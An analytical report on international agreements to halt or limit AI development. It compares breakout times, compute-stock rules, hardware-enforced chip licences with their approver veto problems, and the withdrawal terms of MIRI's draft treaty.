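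Gan also assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If growing compute shortens that window too, and a decisive advantage takes as much progress as the leader would make in its first 12 months at full speed, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

The result also depends on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 40% in a race and 10% under the agreement. Gan's simulation of AI development gives 80% for a race and 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. With Gan's figures, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. After 6.1 months, safety research would have made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, and the agreement would hold from then until month 10.4.

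If the follower cheats from the first day of the planned 36-month pause and the leader waits until the scheduled end, the follower overtakes the leader during the pause. The leader then restarts and still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. Gan acknowledges that the follower's breakout in this scenario would not be decisive if only arriving first mattered. Calling it decisive therefore also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it before either country reached the top.

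The model also has no false alarms, and it counts only the resources that monitoring uses. It leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in, which Coe and Vaynman considered the main obstacle to arms control and which would presumably make the agreement fail sooner. The fall in catch-up time is a firmer result than any of the dates, because it follows whenever capability stays frozen and the follower's research capacity keeps growing, however much governments value winning.

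### Waiting and resuming

A pause may reduce the total danger even if it leads to faster development afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on a single AI developer, separates two sources of risk. Having a model of a given capability in use adds risk every month, and each advance to a stronger model adds risk that depends on how much capability changes. Their sum is a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Development at full speed has an H of 1.386, or a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's judgment.

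Gan then considers the least favourable case for a pause, in which safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 to H, because the existing model remains in use for another year. But compute quadruples during that year, so after resuming, the developer moves through the later stages faster and spends less time with each dangerous model. This reduces H by 0.201. Overall, H falls by 0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%.

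The model in use during a later pause is more capable and more dangerous, so waiting adds more risk, while the risk avoided afterwards changes little. The added and avoided risks are equal for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the overall risk. If safety research works, an early pause can reduce risk far more. In another of Gan's cases, a developer that moves its research compute into safety for the first year, then resumes at its original pace, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

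The result for the case where safety research is useless depends on the danger per month being proportional to the speed of progress. Doubling the speed then doubles the danger per month but halves the number of months, so the total danger of making a given amount of progress stays the same. Gan cites the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner for the objection that the danger per month could rise faster than speed does. For example, developers moving very fast might have less time to notice a fault in one model before building the next.

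Gan does not calculate such a case, but the same equations can be applied to it. Suppose that doubling the speed also doubled the danger of each unit of progress. The faster development after a 12-month pause would then add about 0.29 to H, more than the 0.173 that the pause had avoided. The chance of catastrophe would be about 78%, slightly higher than with no pause.

This is the worry about compute overhang. Gan cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast AI development once the agreement ended. Gan also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. These warnings apply especially to an unplanned collapse, because the developer in Gan's model goes back to devoting its usual half of compute to capability research, while governments in a sudden race might devote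 far more.

### A faster race after a collapse

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that compute under Plan A would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes AI-driven AI research about five times faster. If the deal broke down and a race followed, a transition that would have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

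These figures depend heavily on the estimated returns to compute. In Gan's models, 100 times as much compute makes research 10 times faster, rather than the 25 times estimated here. Work that takes a year would then take about five weeks, which is still very little time for governments to discover a violation and agree on a response. The estimate also assumes that compute grows about five-fold a year until 2033, much faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales that Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

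More countries and companies would also have enough compute to start such a race on their own. Plan A would add a software overhang, because researchers would have to publish new methods, including those judged too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could use the forbidden methods at once, which would make moving first more tempting.

The strength of this objection depends on what would happen without an agreement. If an uncontrolled race would almost certainly end in disaster, a faster race can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept development slow, the agreement could create a new danger.

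Plan A would deter violations by letting each side destroy the other's compute. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, each within the other's reach, and the chips would need regular permission from the rival to keep working. Forethought doubts that the victim of a violation would carry out the threat. Both countries would lose their data centres, and to prevent rapid rebuilding they would also have to destroy chip factories and much of their automated industry. The violator might already have copied its improved AI systems to a safe place, and even a few days' hesitation could make the response too late.

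### Why keeping today's chips may not be enough

An agreement might let each state keep the chips it has and buy no more. A government could accept this if its rivals did the same, but its chips would still fail over time, and manufacturers would eventually stop supplying parts and software for old models. At an illustrative failure rate of 10% a year, 59% of the chips would be left after five years and 35% after ten. Chips in storage should wear out more slowly, but they would still fall behind newer chips, which do more work for the same electricity.

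A rival that keeps buying chips is a bigger problem. Suppose two countries start with equal stocks of compute, and only one keeps adding to its stock, which grows 2.5-fold a year. The country that stopped has 40% as much compute as its rival after one year and about 6% after three. If the rival's stock doubles every six months, as in Gan's models, the figure after three years is less than 2%. The country that stopped might still have every chip in its reserve, but they would offer almost no protection if the agreement collapsed. A state would therefore want any right to keep compute to depend on how much others held and to cover replacement chips.

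Plan A includes a reserve of this kind, in which countries would hold some chips in "cold storage", outside the threat of mutual destruction. According to Forethought, the stored compute would follow the shares held before the deal: 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. By 2040, the United States would have 35% of total compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%. If the two powers destroyed each other's working data centres, China's compute would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth. This would give China a reason not to carry out the threat that holds the agreement together, even if the United States had cheated.

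### Freezing, enlarging or reducing stocks

The rule on compute stocks affects both how soon a cheat could succeed and how willing states are to sign. The breakout times below come from Gan's equation for the follower. Gan applied it only to a growing stock. The figures for a freeze and for cuts are illustrative calculations that set compute growth to zero.

| Rule | Time for the follower to catch up after it starts cheating | Effect on willingness to join |
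|---|---|---|
| Freeze stocks, with replacements | About 15 months, whenever it starts | Preserves present shares, which suits the leader better than a state that hoped to catch up |
| Let stocks grow under monitoring | 12 months at the start, 5.7 after two years | Easiest to accept at first, but fear of a breakout grows |
| Reduce stocks in step | About 18 months after both cut by half, 24 after both cut by nine-tenths | Hardest to accept, especially for states with a weak chip supply |

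A freeze would stop the steady fall in catch-up time. It would have to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips, or states could gain more of it by replacing old chips with faster ones. It would also have to limit chip production, because factories running at full speed would soon produce a new stock for anyone who left the agreement. Forethought leans towards starting with such a freeze, which would ban new compute and new chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. States could later allow more chips if that proved safe, but if they let stocks grow first, they would find it very hard to make companies destroy chips.

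Forethought also sees serious drawbacks. Software leaks more easily than hardware, so progress in software could help secret projects. Larger models whose reasoning people can read may also be safer than smaller ones that reach the same capability by less transparent methods. And a freeze at today's shares would lock in the large American lead in compute, so China would refuse if it expected to close the gap on its own.

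Growth under monitoring burdens companies and their customers the least, because they could keep buying chips for permitted uses. It could also attract a lagging state by letting it grow faster than the leader, as China would under Plan A. But Forethought objects that this would put China in a much stronger position to win a race if the agreement collapsed, and Gan's results imply that it would shorten the response window further. For the agreement to last, inspectors would have to detect violations faster each year, or the parties would have to agree on an earlier restart.

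If states cut their compute in step, breakout time would lengthen, probably by more than the table shows if the cuts were deep. In Gan's equation, the follower absorbs the leader's ideas at the same rate however few chips it has, though in practice it would need compute to use them. A training run that occupied a country's entire stock for three months would take six months on half of it and two and a half years on a tenth. The same cuts would slow a victim's response to cheating and leave less compute for civilian work.

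Deep cuts also make hidden chips more important. A secret stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents would equal 5% of a permitted stock of 10 million, but 50% of a permitted stock of 1 million. Governments could cut in stages and verify each stage before starting the next, so that neither side gave up much before seeing the other do the same. Even then, hundreds of thousands of chips are already unaccounted for, so a cautious government would probably want to stop cutting well before a rival's hidden stock could match its permitted one.

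## Hardware that enforces the rules, and what happens when states disagree

With flexHEG processors, states could lose the use of their chips just by missing a deadline for agreeing on new rules, even if no one had cheated or left the agreement.

In the design that Petrie and colleagues describe, an AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a smaller *guarantee processor*. All data to or from the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can block work that breaks a set of rules. It can also sign statements about the chip's work, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone forces the enclosure open, a separate circuit erases the secret keys that make the statements believable and can also ruin the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

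An agreement could use the reporting function alone. The risk of a shutdown comes from the blocking function, because states would have to agree on what the chips block and keep agreeing as AI changes.

### Why permission has to expire

A chip's owner controls every cable connected to it and could block any shutdown command. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to make it depend on a licence that expires. The chip stops unless it receives a new licence, so the owner can't keep it running by blocking messages.

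Aarne and Petrie apply the same principle to the rules of an international agreement. In their basic configuration, a small group of *approvers*, probably major states or blocs, controls the rules. The factory builds the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor, which uses them to verify the approvers' signatures. New rules arrive as an update to the processor's built-in software, and the processor installs the update only if every approver has signed it. Each version expires after a set period, three months in their example, measured by a clock on the device. If the owner has not installed a newer version by then, the chip locks down.

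*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the companion report on engineering, describes a variant in which a chip regularly needs a new licence that specifies the oldest version of the rules it may run. The licence can reach the chip by any channel, so a state could not avoid the rules by disconnecting its chips from the internet.

Without expiry, an owner could ignore stricter rules indefinitely, or wait until rivals had installed them and then be the only one still able to break them. A three-month lifetime limits this to three months. A shorter lifetime brings new rules into force sooner but gives the approvers more deadlines that they could miss. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month at first, while engineers are still finding faults, then longer periods. They suggest shorter periods again if AI starts to develop very fast, but the approvers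 could then face more frequent deadlines when they have the most to disagree about.

If version 1 of the rules expires on 31 March before all the approvers have signed version 2, every member's chips lock down, including those of states that obeyed every rule and wanted a deal. Aarne and Petrie point out that this would make the system unstable and let approvers extract excessive concessions. Their basic configuration therefore lets a smaller number of approvers extend the old version's lifetime.

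### Three approvers and one deadline

How well an extension works depends on how many signatures it needs. Suppose there are three approvers, A, B and C. A and B want version 2 to lower the compute threshold because of new evidence of danger, but C refuses to sign it.

If an extension needs only one signature, C can sign it alone, and everyone's chips keep running under version 1. Nobody can threaten a shutdown, because all three states would have to refuse to sign. But cheating becomes easy. If C gives way and signs version 2, it could also secretly sign an extension of version 1 and keep using the looser rules in some of its data centres. Chips running on that extension cannot detect that a stricter version exists.

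If an extension needs two signatures, C cannot shut the system down or secretly keep the old rules by itself, but any two states can do both. Aarne and Petrie point out that two approvers could make demands of the third by threatening to withhold their signatures. C could be even worse off, because an extension is only a signed message. Unless the members had to publish every extension, A and B could load one onto their own chips and not give it to C, whose chips would then lock down while theirs kept running.

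If an extension needs all three signatures, no state can keep the old rules without the consent of the other two. But C can now shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign, and can demand concessions in return for its signature. Refusing would also lock C's own chips, as long as the states exchange signatures simultaneously. Otherwise, the last state to sign could keep the completed extension for itself.

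| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Refusals needed for a shutdown | Who can hold whom hostage | Who could secretly keep the looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Three | Nobody | Any one state |
| Two | Two | Any two states can hold the third | Any two states together |
| Three | One | Any one state can hold the other two | Nobody, unless all three agree |

With n approvers and m signatures needed, a shutdown takes n − m + 1 refusals and a secret extension takes m signatures. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a given n, making one abuse harder makes the other easier. More approvers would help with both. With five approvers and three signatures, for example, either abuse would need three states, but all five would have to sign any new rules. Aarne and Petrie expect a larger group to be slower and to tolerate more risk, since no rule can be stricter than the group's most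 risk-tolerant member will accept.

The number of signatures required also determines who benefits from a deadlock. If one signature is enough, the old rules continue, and a state that likes them can stop negotiating. If all three are needed, AI work stops, which suits whichever state fears AI most or depends on it least.

A state that locks everyone's chips also loses the use of its own, so the state that would lose the least has the most leverage. By Epoch AI's estimates of national shares, a worldwide lockdown would take about seven times as much compute from the United States as from China. A state would also lose less if it had chips without guarantee processors. Every approver therefore has a reason to keep some ordinary chips outside the system as a fallback, though the others could reasonably suspect that it planned to cheat with them.

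### The remedies and their weaknesses

Secret extensions would be riskier if each chip had to prove which version of the rules it was running, a check called *attestation*, and could not return to an earlier version after installing a new one. The members could then let a single state extend the rules on its own and still hope to catch any state that did so secretly. But inspectors can only check chips they know about. A government could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit, and the other members could not easily tell whether the chips were really lost or were in a hidden data centre.

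Aarne and Petrie suggest licensing each chip individually, so that the authorities could withhold the licence from any chip that went missing. An authority with this power could also switch off the chips of a state it dislikes. To limit the power, the members could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop working only if all of them refused. A small country could then keep its chips running with the support of just one of these states, but that state could also license chips that the country was hiding.

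Aarne and Petrie also propose keeping each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. Petrie and Aarne explain that a state can prove it signed an update by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign one is harder, because it would probably need evidence from every device that holds its key. The other states would also have to be confident that they knew of every such device.

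Another remedy is for a chip whose rules expire to revert to a *baseline ruleset* instead of locking down. This is a restrictive set of permissions that nobody can revoke, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a small enough cluster, as well as specific jobs that the authorities had previously approved as safe, such as running a tested model or a common scientific simulation. If the baseline covered most ordinary uses, hospitals and banks could keep working through a deadlock, and refusing to sign would be a much weaker threat. There might then be no need for a separate way to extend the old rules.

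The level of the baseline is hard to choose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme that would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence ran out. At that speed, a three-month training run would take 25 years, but most civilian services would also suffer badly. At 50%, the same run would take six months, so the baseline would hardly restrain anyone. The approvers also could not make users install repairs to the baseline, so any loophole in it could stay open permanently. Irrevocably approving a model is similarly risky, because its dangers may emerge only after people have used it for some time. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early flexHEG devices. Even with one, they expect major states to reject any arrangement that could shut them out of the most advanced AI research indefinitely.

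Supermajority voting would remove the single-state veto. If new rules needed 7 votes out of 10, a state or bloc would need 4 votes to block them. In general, if k of n votes must be in favour, blocking takes n − k + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few.) Petrie and Aarne add that the required majority could depend on the change, with a small one for adjusting a number within a fixed range and a larger one for replacing the whole system. This should prevent some deadlocks over routine matters.

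The drawback is that the majority could act against a minority. It could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, perhaps to make that country share its technology. Updates can also change who approves later updates, so a majority might take away a member's vote. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes, which would in effect bring back the veto. They acknowledge that states might accept majority rule if they did not know who its future targets would be, but the United States and China could probably guess.

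A *ratchet* would let the rules become looser but never stricter. The simplest way to build one is to drop forced updates, because owners would then install only the updates that gave them more freedom. Of all these remedies, a ratchet best protects existing access, because no chip would expire and no approver could cause a lockdown. But members could not tighten a rule when they learned of a new danger, or make owners fix a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie see a use for a ratchet after a serious AI accident, when states might ban all large computations and then add exceptions as they learned which were safe. If the states then deadlocked, the chips would keep running, but under emergency rules that were meant to be temporary.

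Petrie and colleagues also describe *binding commitments*, which need no approvers. Each state commits its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, cannot withdraw during that period, and can prove to the others that it has made the commitment. If the commitment isn't renewed, the chips return to their owner's control when the period ends. Members would renew well before then to avoid a sudden lapse. If they renewed one-year commitments after nine months, for example, a refusal would give everyone else three months' warning. A state that fears losing its compute should find this much easier to accept than a lockdown. But if members failed to agree on a renewal, everyone's chips would be released on a date known in advance, and governments might spend the months before it preparing to race.

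### The case for keeping the veto

The power to shut everything down may be desirable. Aarne and Petrie set out the argument that AI development could affect everyone's survival, so it should proceed only while all the major parties consent. Weaker approvers could also use a veto to bargain for a fairer share of AI's benefits, or for stricter safety rules than the leading state would choose by itself. Belfield likens joint approval of training runs to distributing a veto, and sees a further advantage in that a smuggled chip is of little use without the approval.

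This argument is more persuasive for AI research than for ordinary use. Stopping a training run may delay a new model, but stopping every chip would also interrupt work unrelated to the dispute. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest applying the veto only to chips used for research and development, and leaving the others on a baseline that prevents them from being used for it. This requires the kind of baseline they consider too difficult for early devices. It also divides a stock of largely identical chips into two classes, and a state would have to decide years ahead how many of each it needed.

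A veto can also serve purposes unrelated to safety. An approver could withhold its signature over tariffs or a border dispute, and the device could not distinguish that refusal from one based on risk. The leading AI developer would have the most to lose in such a dispute. It might still accept a veto if it thought an uncontrolled race was very dangerous, but then it would probably sign an agreement with a milder mechanism too.

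### Chips that report and chips that block

States could avoid expiry and lockdown with a *verification-based agreement*. Chips or inspectors would show what each state had computed, and the other states would respond to violations. Petrie and Aarne note that voluntary updates are enough for this kind of agreement, because a chip's report includes the version of the rules it checked. In a *ruleset-based agreement*, the chips themselves block forbidden work, under rules that members can change only jointly.

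A verification-based agreement could collapse overnight because of compute overhang: each state would still have working chips that it could immediately put to forbidden uses. But if one state did this, its rivals could do the same as soon as they found out.

A government could not leave a ruleset-based agreement so abruptly, because it could not rewrite the rules on its own chips. It would have to make or buy chips without guarantee processors, and others would have time to notice. If chip production kept growing at its recent rate, a state with free access to the factories might need a year or so to leave. A state without such access could remain bound for much longer. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone. This would slow every state's exit, but if the members then quarrelled and their chips expired, no bloc could make replacements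 by itself.

Aarne and Petrie are more worried about a one-sided failure. Suppose one state discovered a flaw that let it free many of its own chips, while its rivals' chips still obeyed the rules. If that state were also an approver, it could refuse to sign any new version that would loosen the restrictions on the others. If extensions needed its signature too, it could let their chips expire. The safeguards that stop states from leaving the agreement would then keep its rivals restricted. Aarne and Petrie think even this possibility could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to many major states, and that a state facing such a disadvantage might take drastic action to prevent it.

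Nobody knows how likely such a flaw is, because nobody has built the hardware. Ansari lists repeated security failures in a related technology, Intel's secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside ordinary commercial processors. Governments could demand much better testing than commercial buyers do, but they would also have to defend against foreign intelligence services.

To guard against a hidden weakness, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock down if the two processors gave different results. If either bloc tried to exploit a secret flaw in its own processor, the other's would expose it. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the price of a chip. A fault in either processor could also disable the chip, giving states one more way to lose compute when nobody has broken a rule.

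Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, as long as reporting was enough to deal with the danger, because a state that cheated would have a smaller chance of winning the race that followed. They make an exception for a world in which a short burst of forbidden computing could give one side a decisive advantage. If states could detect violations almost immediately, a cheating state might have to gain that advantage within a few hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible in April 2025. It would be more plausible if Forethought is right that a transition to far more powerful AI could take less than a day by 2040. States might then want chips that blocked the most dangerous training runs and only reported on everything else, a combination Aarne and Petrie also consider promising.

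A government that mainly fears losing compute should prefer chips that only report violations, because its hardware would still work if the agreement collapsed. A government more worried about a rival's sudden breakout has more reason to accept chips that block violations, but only if it trusts the hardware to restrict both sides equally.

### How mature the hardware is in 2026

The parts of the system that could lock a state out of its computing power are the least developed. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative.

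| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What a deadlock between states would do to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | They keep working |
| Checking a chip's location by software | Near-term | They keep working |
| FlexHEG reports on training | Requires research and development | They keep working |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires research and development | They stop when their licences expire |
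| Joint approval of training runs by several states | Speculative | New runs cannot start |

The last column is an inference from how each mechanism works. Ansari found no prototype of joint approval and lists as an open question what should happen when a signatory does not respond. So engineers have not yet settled the technical side of the case in which a failed negotiation would cut off compute. Ansari also considers the objection to remote disablement more political than technical, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them.

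*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a slightly more hopeful assessment of a related idea, in which chips run only the jobs that a verifier has approved in advance. It rates this as moderately feasible within two to five years, but warns that a verifier might need substantial access to a developer's algorithms to judge a job, and that securing the restriction on existing chips could be very difficult.

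Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG hardware to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the second half of the decade. They estimated that chips with built-in guarantee processors would replace ordinary ones in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. Even if a manufacturer had begun when they wrote, in April 2025, the replacement would come between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread enough, so if work began in late 2026, they would reach that point in 2032 at the earliest.

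Equipment added to existing chips could arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne thought that within one to three years a project could develop enclosures that show signs of tampering. These would be enough for an agreement based on reporting, where states need only know that someone has interfered with a chip. An agreement based on blocking needs a mechanism that disables the chip before an intruder can remove its restrictions. That is harder to build, so the reporting version is likely to be available first, even if governments prefer blocking.

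The systems in commercial use are much simpler. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, and covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about half a percent of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia now plans to require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence.

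Location checks have the best technical evidence behind them. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the delay shows the maximum distance between them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that developers had demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips by 2025. The American semiconductor industry's association nevertheless objected in March 2026 that the requirements of the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, were untested and might be unworkable. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster said the representatives put nothing in writing.

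The act would make chipmakers track their advanced chips and report suspected diversions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It would not let anyone switch the chips off. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but it had not yet passed. According to Infobae, Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to check their licences before operating. That would be closer to the flexHEG licence, but presumably only the United States could refuse a licence.

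*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to such hardware is persuading Nvidia, TSMC and other manufacturers to adopt it, rather than technical feasibility. The slow spread of location checks supports this. The argument is less convincing for control shared between rival states, because Ansari found nothing to adopt yet.

States may be able to verify each other's computing without putting anything inside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. These would record a short mathematical fingerprint of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind a fingerprint and have a secure facility check it for violations. The two sides would not need a processor they both trusted. The design has not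 yet been built, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. If it worked, a diplomatic deadlock would presumably leave the chips running, since the equipment would sit outside them.

States do not need new hardware to shut chips down. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically sufficient to gather all AI chips into monitored facilities, keep any that inspectors cannot verify switched off, and cut the power to a whole building as a last resort. If an agreement required the power to stay off until everyone consented, a deadlock could leave states without compute long before flexHEG chips exist. But a government with data centres on its own territory could expel the inspectors and turn the power back on, whereas it could not restart a chip whose permission had expired.

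## What draft treaties would let states keep

The most detailed proposals would let states keep working chips while an agreement lasted, but a state that withdrew by the rules would have few or none. The fullest text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Its fifteen articles are written for a coalition led by the United States and China, which would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give other countries more say. Scher and colleagues stress that they are not policymakers or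 experts in international law, and that many of their numbers are guesses.

### Chips that stay where they are

The MIRI agreement would give each government 120 days to bring every group of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities that it had declared to the coalition. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands if their owners accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could also buy chips from owners who preferred to sell.

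Governments and companies would therefore keep their chips at the start but lose much of their freedom to move them. Each state would update its register of chips every 90 days. Before moving any, it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the coalition's technical body to approve. Inspectors would supervise the scrapping of chips, even broken ones. A state worried about sabotage could not lawfully scatter its chips around the country, and the technical body could tell it to gather them into fewer places. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because rivals could more easily watch and attack concentrated chips in a crisis, and the prospect of attack should deter cheating. A government planning for the agreement's collapse would worry that its chips were easier to attack.

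Owners could keep running existing models, including those too large to train under the new rules. They could train small models, using up to 10²² FLOP, without permission. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal unless the technical body made an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the leading ones of mid-2025, took about three times the 10²⁴ limit to train. Hospitals and banks would therefore keep the AI services they had when the agreement began, but could expect little improvement.

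How much a state kept would also depend on when it signed. Scher and colleagues would allow old models to keep running because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warn that if developers build models that are dangerous to run, an agreement would have to control everyday use as well as training. Controlling use would require far more intrusive checks, and a state that signed later might have to switch off models it already relied on.

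Members would also ban research into better AI chips and better ways to make them, so a reserve of old chips should lose its value more slowly than it would now. The coalition's governing council could limit yearly chip production to replacements and a modest expansion. The stated purpose is to stop states from building up stocks that would shorten their breakout time after withdrawal. But the United States and China would both have to agree to the limit. If either refused, stocks could keep growing, which in Gan's model leaves a victim less and less time to respond to cheating.

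### Who could switch them off

A state could lose the use of its chips without violating the treaty. If the technical body decided that it could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This might happen often in the early years. Scher and colleagues expect that today's chips would need either constant on-site monitoring or a shutdown until better technology arrived, and they adopt an estimate of two to five years for developing secure monitoring hardware. They also list, as a possible method, hardware that would let the council disable chips remotely when it could not verify compliance.

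The council would at first have two members, the United States and China. It could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. These rules would apparently let either power block a shutdown of its own data centres, a protection no other country would have. The two powers could also amend the whole agreement between themselves, while other countries in the agreement could only make recommendations.

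A deadlock between the two powers would do much less damage under this arrangement than if chips needed licences that expired. If they could not agree on a new rule, the old one would stay in force. The head of the technical body could tighten a training limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either side's inspectors could stop training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP by refusing to sign, but services built on existing models would continue. The drawback is that either power could block a stricter limit even if new technology had made it necessary.

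The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the council fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. Most decisions need only a majority, and ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to tighten a limit. The United States or China could therefore lose a vote about its own chips. However, the draft has no remote off-switch or production limit, and any member could veto an amendment to the main text. A training run could also go ahead if the new agency did not answer the request within 30 days, although the agency could extend that deadline.

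The two texts also differ on who would see the information collected. In the treaty draft, the agency would keep the details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, which resembles the third-party inspections that Coe and Vaynman suggested. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body share all its information with the US and Chinese governments, because they think both would insist on checking compliance themselves. A middle-sized country would have good reason to prefer the treaty draft, which would give it a chance of a council seat and would not automatically give the two strongest members a full account of its computing.

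### What a state has left when it leaves

Both texts would last indefinitely and have nearly the same exit clause. A state may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year, it must either send its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a coalition-approved custodian abroad or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, members may still use force against its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

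Elsewhere in the agreement, destruction is a last resort against a member that keeps breaking the rules. Sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council would normally come first, though members could act faster in an emergency. The exit clause would impose much the same loss on a state that had broken no rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the clause goes further than any withdrawal terms they readily found in past treaties. They defend it by arguing that one state's departure could start a race among the others, and that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

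This clause is the worst one for a state that fears being left without compute. Aarne and Petrie's values include a 10% risk that a race ends in catastrophe. With those values, a state certain to lose the race if the agreement collapses should join only if the chance of collapse is below about a third. If the government put the risk of catastrophe at 90%, joining would make sense even with a 90% chance of collapse. The clause is therefore acceptable mainly to governments that share MIRI's view that a race would probably kill everyone, since they would care little about keeping chips for one.

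The clause may also encourage states to break the treaty rather than withdraw lawfully. A government that gives notice must give up its chips under supervision over a year, while one that expels the inspectors keeps its chips but risks sanctions or attack. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents left in its data centres could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in less than three hours. A nuclear-armed power that doubted anyone would attack it would have little reason to withdraw lawfully, so in practice the clause would probably bind only weaker states.

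Scher and colleagues describe tougher barriers to withdrawal that they left out of their draft treaty. The United States and China could install kill switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Chips could require licences from several countries, or states could put their main data centres in third countries that would seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew. Each barrier would make a sudden exit harder, but would also let a hostile partner do more damage to a state that wanted to stay.

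The exit clause covers one state leaving a coalition that survives, but has no terms for the end of the coalition. If the United States and China both gave notice, each would have to disable its chips or hand them to an approved custodian. By the end of the year there might be no working council to check that the other had done so, so neither would be likely to go first. Drafters could require a state that left alone to surrender its chips, but let members regain full use of theirs in matched stages if the agreement lapsed. This would roughly preserve the balance between them, although it would not prevent the race that might follow.

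### Chip supply as the reward for membership

Belfield proposed controlling the supply of new chips rather than the existing stock. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. Belfield modeled this on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions on exporting nuclear material. Members could keep developing the most advanced AI under national regulation that the agency had checked. A state that lost its supply could regain it by complying again.

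Belfield would build the system in four steps. Chipmakers and sellers would give each chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Auditors would then randomly check who held the chips. Later chips would have security hardware, which might allow location checks, joint control by several parties and remote enforcement. Members would not withhold chips from states outside the system until the fourth step.

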